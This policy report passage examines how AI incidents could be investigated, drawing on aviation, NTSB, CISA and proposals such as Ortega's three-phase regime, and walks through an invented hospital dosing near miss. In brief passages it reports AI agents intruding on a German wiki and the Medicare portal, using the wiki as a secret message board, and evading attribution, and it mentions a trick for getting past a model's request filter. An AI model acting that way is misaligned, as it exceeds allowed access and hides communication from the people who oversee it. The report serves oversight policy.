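An authority can rate a report correctly and still do nothing, and US courts will rarely intervene. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court told judges to presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, partly because agencies must choose how to use limited staff and money.

Some laws oblige an agency to answer. Anyone can ask NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate a suspected defect in a car. The agency has 120 days to decide, and if it refuses it must publish its reasons. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that judges cannot review such a refusal, so the person who asked may get only an explanation. EU data protection law is stronger, because someone who complains to a data protection authority can go to court if they hear nothing about progress or the outcome within three months.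 The EU AI Act will give national authorities seven days to take "appropriate measures" after a company reports a serious incident with a high-risk system, but it does not require them to publish what they decide.

For a report to lead to change, one agency must be responsible for it and decide by a set date whether to investigate. The agency needs the power to secure evidence before it disappears, and must then publish its findings. Whoever receives its advice must reply, and somebody must check that the fix works.

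### No-blame investigation in aviation

Aviation has most of these parts. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative. Investigators should send out a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish within a year. A country that receives a safety recommendation from another has 90 days to describe what it will do or explain why it won't act.

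Even when investigators don't assign blame, prosecutors, regulators and victims can bring their own cases to hold people responsible, but they have to build them separately. Annex 13 restricts the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the safety investigation. A country's authorities can, however, release them if they decide the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations, in which witnesses might say less.

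### Recommendations without the power to compel

The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash, cannot order anyone to act on its findings, so it issues recommendations. The Department of Transportation must reply to each one in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal. The board publishes the correspondence, rates each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and keeps the recommendation open until it is satisfied with the response or gives up.

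The board has long reported that recipients act favourably on about four in five of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body with no power to compel, but the figure may overstate the board's influence. Investigators may avoid recommending changes that nobody will accept, and a recommendation counts as a success even if it takes decades. The board first called for automatic train control after a 1969 collision in Connecticut. Congress required it in 2008, after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020.

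The duty to reply also does not cover private companies. In 2017, after its investigation of the fatal Autopilot crash, the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to stop drivers from using automated steering in conditions it was not designed for. The other five replied, but the board's chairman said in February 2020 that Tesla had not answered in more than 880 days. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards, but only after a separate investigation by NHTSA, which can order recalls.

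Even a deadly accident does not guarantee quick action. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Eighteen months later, the NTSB's chair was still urging Congress to end a standoff over rival safety bills (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

The board's advice is often followed because its findings are public and technically hard to dispute, and because it repeats its recommendations. It also gets more cooperation than its legal powers alone would produce. Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* describes the power to subpoena as a "crucial backstop" in an industry that usually hands over material willingly. Airlines lose passengers when people are afraid to fly, so they share an interest in preventing the next crash. AI companies share less of this interest, since a failure at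 one may send customers to another.

### Deadlines for fixing known flaws

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets deadlines instead of making recommendations. In 2021 it began publishing a catalogue of software flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and ordered federal agencies to fix each one by a given date. In June 2026 it replaced that order with one that puts high-risk flaws first and lets agencies defer the rest (CISA, 2026).

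Four facts determine the urgency, according to ExecutiveGov: whether the vulnerable device is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. Depending on these facts, an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to act, or can wait for its next scheduled upgrade (VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*). For the most urgent flaws, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. Staff can establish the four facts quickly, as they can with the EU's thresholds for financial firms.

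The order's effectiveness depends on how well compliance is checked. Agencies report their progress to a central dashboard, but IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) warns that the dashboard relies on agencies to keep it up to date, and that many have blocked the addresses CISA uses to scan their systems from outside. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 order carried no penalty for missing a deadline. That order still seems to have helped. The security-ratings company Bitsight found in 2024 that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to fix the listed flaws on time, although other differences between the two groups may contribute to this.

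CISA can give these orders only to civilian federal agencies, one of its officials told AFCEA, a military communications association. It cannot order a private AI developer to fix a flaw. The guidance also doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. That gap would be much larger for AI, where unwanted behaviour is harder to remove.

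### Proposals for AI

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives the most complete proposal, a regime with three phases. The first is the "national security case" discussed above. In the second, the developer's 24-hour report goes to an emergency phone line or an inbox that officials monitor around the clock, and a government agency coordinates containment. In the third, the agency can demand logs, documents and access to the model, and can order every relevant developer to fix the weakness it finds.

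Ortega works through a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. Someone uses an AI model to write convincing fake emails to the grid's employees. The developer reports this six hours after discovering it, and the agency warns the grid company. Twenty days after the report, with the danger over, investigators start looking for the cause. They discover a new trick for getting past the filter that screens users' requests. The agency then makes developers test their systems against similar tricks before deployment, including those whose models the attacker never used.

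The main advantage over the NTSB is the power to bind a whole industry, since the NTSB relies on the FAA to turn its findings into rules. One of Ortega's examples is the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407, after which the FAA raised the minimum experience for co-pilots to 1,500 flight hours. Congress had demanded that change, but the NTSB had not recommended it, and both pilots on the flight already had more than 1,500 hours. So a binding rule made after an accident does not necessarily follow from what investigators found.

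The proposal also sets a strict deadline for the company but none for the agency, so a developer could report an incident within six hours and never hear back. The agency may choose whether to investigate, and Ortega leaves the criteria for that choice to later research.

Others want an investigator separate from the regulator. CSET recommends an independent board to find the root causes of significant AI incidents. Two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, propose a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. It would investigate only when clear triggers applied, and the law would protect some confidential information. They suggest that one agency could have priority, to avoid duplicate inquiries. This would save companies work, but other agencies should still be able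 to investigate. California's investigation of OpenAI, for example, found alleged incidents that the company had not made public.

The United States has tried a similar board before. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, published well-regarded reports on major hacks, but it had no subpoena power and rested on an executive order instead of a statute. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a new attempt in Congress this November. A statute with fixed terms for members would make the new board harder to dissolve.

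Two other congressional proposals deal with earlier steps. The FRONTIER Act would name a single official in the Commerce Department to receive incident reports (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). The planned SAFE AI Act would combine incident reporting with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its sponsors have published an outline but not yet a bill.

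### What GovAI would require

GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It notes that current EU rules don't require outside investigations or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Its other recommendations cover the evidence an investigator would need and what happens after the investigation.

One option is to specify which data developers must preserve. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers could keep complete logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. The default period would be longer for agents with access to something like a user's bank account. Storing everything forever would be simpler, but it would create a large archive of private conversations.

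GovAI also calls for more reliable "agent attribution", meaning ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. During the Hugging Face breach, neither company knew at first whose agents they were. Agents could attach a signed identifier to their requests, but an agent trying to hide could leave it off, so the developer would also need to record outgoing traffic in logs that its agents cannot alter.

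Finally, under GovAI's proposal, developers would write a plan to fix each failure, and someone would confirm that they had carried it out. This is the step that voluntary investigations most clearly lack. METR and Redwood could not have checked OpenAI's planned fixes, because their agreement with the company excluded those fixes.

### A duty to give reasons

None of these proposals clearly requires an authority to explain why it did not act on a report. The following rule is this report's own illustration of how a law could require this. Within five working days of receiving a report that passes triage, the lead agency would have to publish a decision of no more than a page, even if it decided to do nothing. The decision would state what happened, whether the agency has the power to act, what it will do, why, and what new fact would change the decision.

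The rule could have made a difference in California, where the emergency office would have had to issue a reasoned decision on the Hugging Face breach that addressed the deception clause in SB 53. If the office had concluded that the law was too narrow, legislators would have had its analysis in August. They would also have learned if the office lacked staff who could judge the question.

There are reasonable objections to requiring written reasons. Staff who must justify hundreds of refusals may paste the same paragraph into each one, though an outside auditor could check a random sample for this. Written reasons also give lawyers something to attack, which could make officials cautious about what they admit. To limit this, the law could let courts order an agency to publish a missing decision but not replace the agency's decision with their own.

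The workload looks manageable if the duty covers only reports that pass triage. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 108 of 1,000 reports. At two hours per decision, that is 216 hours, or between five and six weeks of one person's time. For the other 892, the agency could publish how many it closed and why.

### One near miss, day by day

In the invented case below, a hospital uses an AI agent to turn doctors' notes into pharmacy orders, and the law gives the lead agency each of the powers described above.

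| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A doctor orders 50 micrograms of fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The agent writes 50 milligrams, a thousand times as much. A pharmacist notices and cancels the order. The hospital switches the agent off and reports the near miss. |
| 1 | The national reporting office names the medical-device regulator as lead agency. The regulator orders the hospital and the developer to preserve their logs, the exact software version and the record of recent changes. |
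| 5 | The regulator publishes its first decision. It will investigate, because the dose would probably have killed the patient and 40 other hospitals use the same agent. It warns all of them. |
| 8 | Two of those hospitals search their records and find the same error. Pharmacists had caught both. |
| 25 | Investigators run the preserved version and find the cause. A recent update had deleted the Greek letter in "50 µg", leaving "50 g". The agent treated 50 grams as impossible and guessed milligrams. |
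| 40 | The regulator publishes its findings without any patient data. It recommends that the developer restore the missing letter and block any order with an unclear unit. |
| 70 | The developer's written reply is due. It accepts the first recommendation but rejects the second, because blocked orders could delay urgent treatment. It offers to send the pharmacist an alert instead. |
| 90 | The regulator tests the new version, accepts the alert as an alternative and publishes the results. |
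| 180 | The regulator repeats the tests, because the developer has updated the model again. |

The order to preserve evidence comes before the decision to investigate, because the logs might be gone by the time a slow decision is made. The warning goes out on day 5, long before anyone knows the cause, because telling hospitals to double-check units takes little effort.

The test on day 90 needs a large sample. If the regulator tries 3,000 orders and finds no errors, it can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 0.1 percent (3 divided by 3,000). If the hospitals place 20,000 such orders a month, that still allows for up to about 20 dangerous errors a month. Lowering that limit to one a month would take about 60,000 error-free tests, and the test orders would have to resemble real ones. Until then, the pharmacists should keep checking every order.

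If the facts had been different, the regulator could reasonably have closed the case on day 5. Its decision might have read: "We will not investigate. The error came from a template that this hospital wrote and has since removed. No other hospital uses it. We will reopen the case if anyone else reports a missing unit." This decision would have given another hospital with the same fault a reason to report it.

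### Capture and secrecy

An investigator that hires its experts from AI companies may go easy on them. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that having no investigator would be worse, because decisions would then rest on companies' unverified claims. That is a good argument for having an investigator, but it does not show that the investigator would be independent. Waiting periods before staff can join a developer would help, but they would make recruitment harder.

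Separating the investigator from the regulator also matters. Congress moved the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. Under Ortega's proposal, the agency that orders safety measures would also investigate why they failed, which would give it an obvious reason to blame the company.

Secrecy can undo the duty to publish. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) from ARI, an American advocacy group, would have the government send accredited examiners into a company when there was cause for concern. The companies' filings would be confidential, and the government would publish one aggregate report a year. This protects trade secrets and security, but readers could not learn from aggregate figures alone whether a particular warning had led to anything. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident* suggests a better default, in which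 officials have to justify secrecy by citing a specific risk and review the decision later. Technical details of an attack would go only to people who need them to assess or fix it.

### Criminal investigations

Safety investigators want people to talk, but defence lawyers often advise their clients not to. American law deals with part of this conflict in advance. If the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, concludes that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the board hands the lead in the investigation to the FBI. Another law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Neither law prevents a prosecution for carelessness. Arizona prosecuted the operator of the Uber car, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not prosecute the company.

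For AI incidents, the two inquiries could share logs and other physical evidence but take statements separately, and prosecutors would not see what employees told the safety investigators. This would make some prosecutions harder. That seems acceptable when the same fault may exist in products that millions of people use, but less so if a company has knowingly hidden a danger.

### Cost

A deadline has little effect if the agency lacks the staff to meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for the government to test each new model before release. Developers could go ahead if officials did not finish in time, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. When an agency misses a deadline on an incident report, the case should instead go to a more senior official and appear on a public list.

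A small board would probably be affordable, at roughly $20 million a year. If it ran 20 full investigations a year, each with five people for six months, it would need 50 full-time staff, who would cost $12.5 million at $250,000 each. Computing would add $8 million if every investigation used as much as METR and Redwood's did. The total is about twice what Congress gave the US standards agency's AI centre in 2024, but about a seventh of the NTSB's annual budget.

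Some preparation costs far less. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists to rank ways of improving AI security, and incident response plans came third for cost-effectiveness. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services and disclose that they could profit from some of the recommendations.

### Incidents in several countries

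According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI's agents intruded on a German wiki as well as the Australian Medicare portal, and used the wiki as a secret message board. In aviation, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation. That rule would not work well here, because Germany and Australia could each investigate what happened on their own servers, but the logs and the engineers were in California.

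It would make more sense for the developer's home country to lead the investigation, since it can compel the developer to provide evidence. Affected countries would be entitled to send representatives, as they are after a plane crash. But the home country may also be the most reluctant to embarrass one of its leading companies, so the affected countries should receive a copy of the preserved evidence and be free to publish their own findings if the lead country misses its deadline. Countries can also agree to hand an investigation over. In 2014, Ukraine handed the Netherlands the safety investigation of Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which had been shot down over Ukrainian territory with 196 Dutch citizens on board.

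Rivals such as the United States and China are unlikely to reach such an agreement. *The First 72 Hours* proposes a more modest arrangement for them, in which officials could use a technical channel set up beforehand to exchange limited evidence before either government publicly blamed the other.
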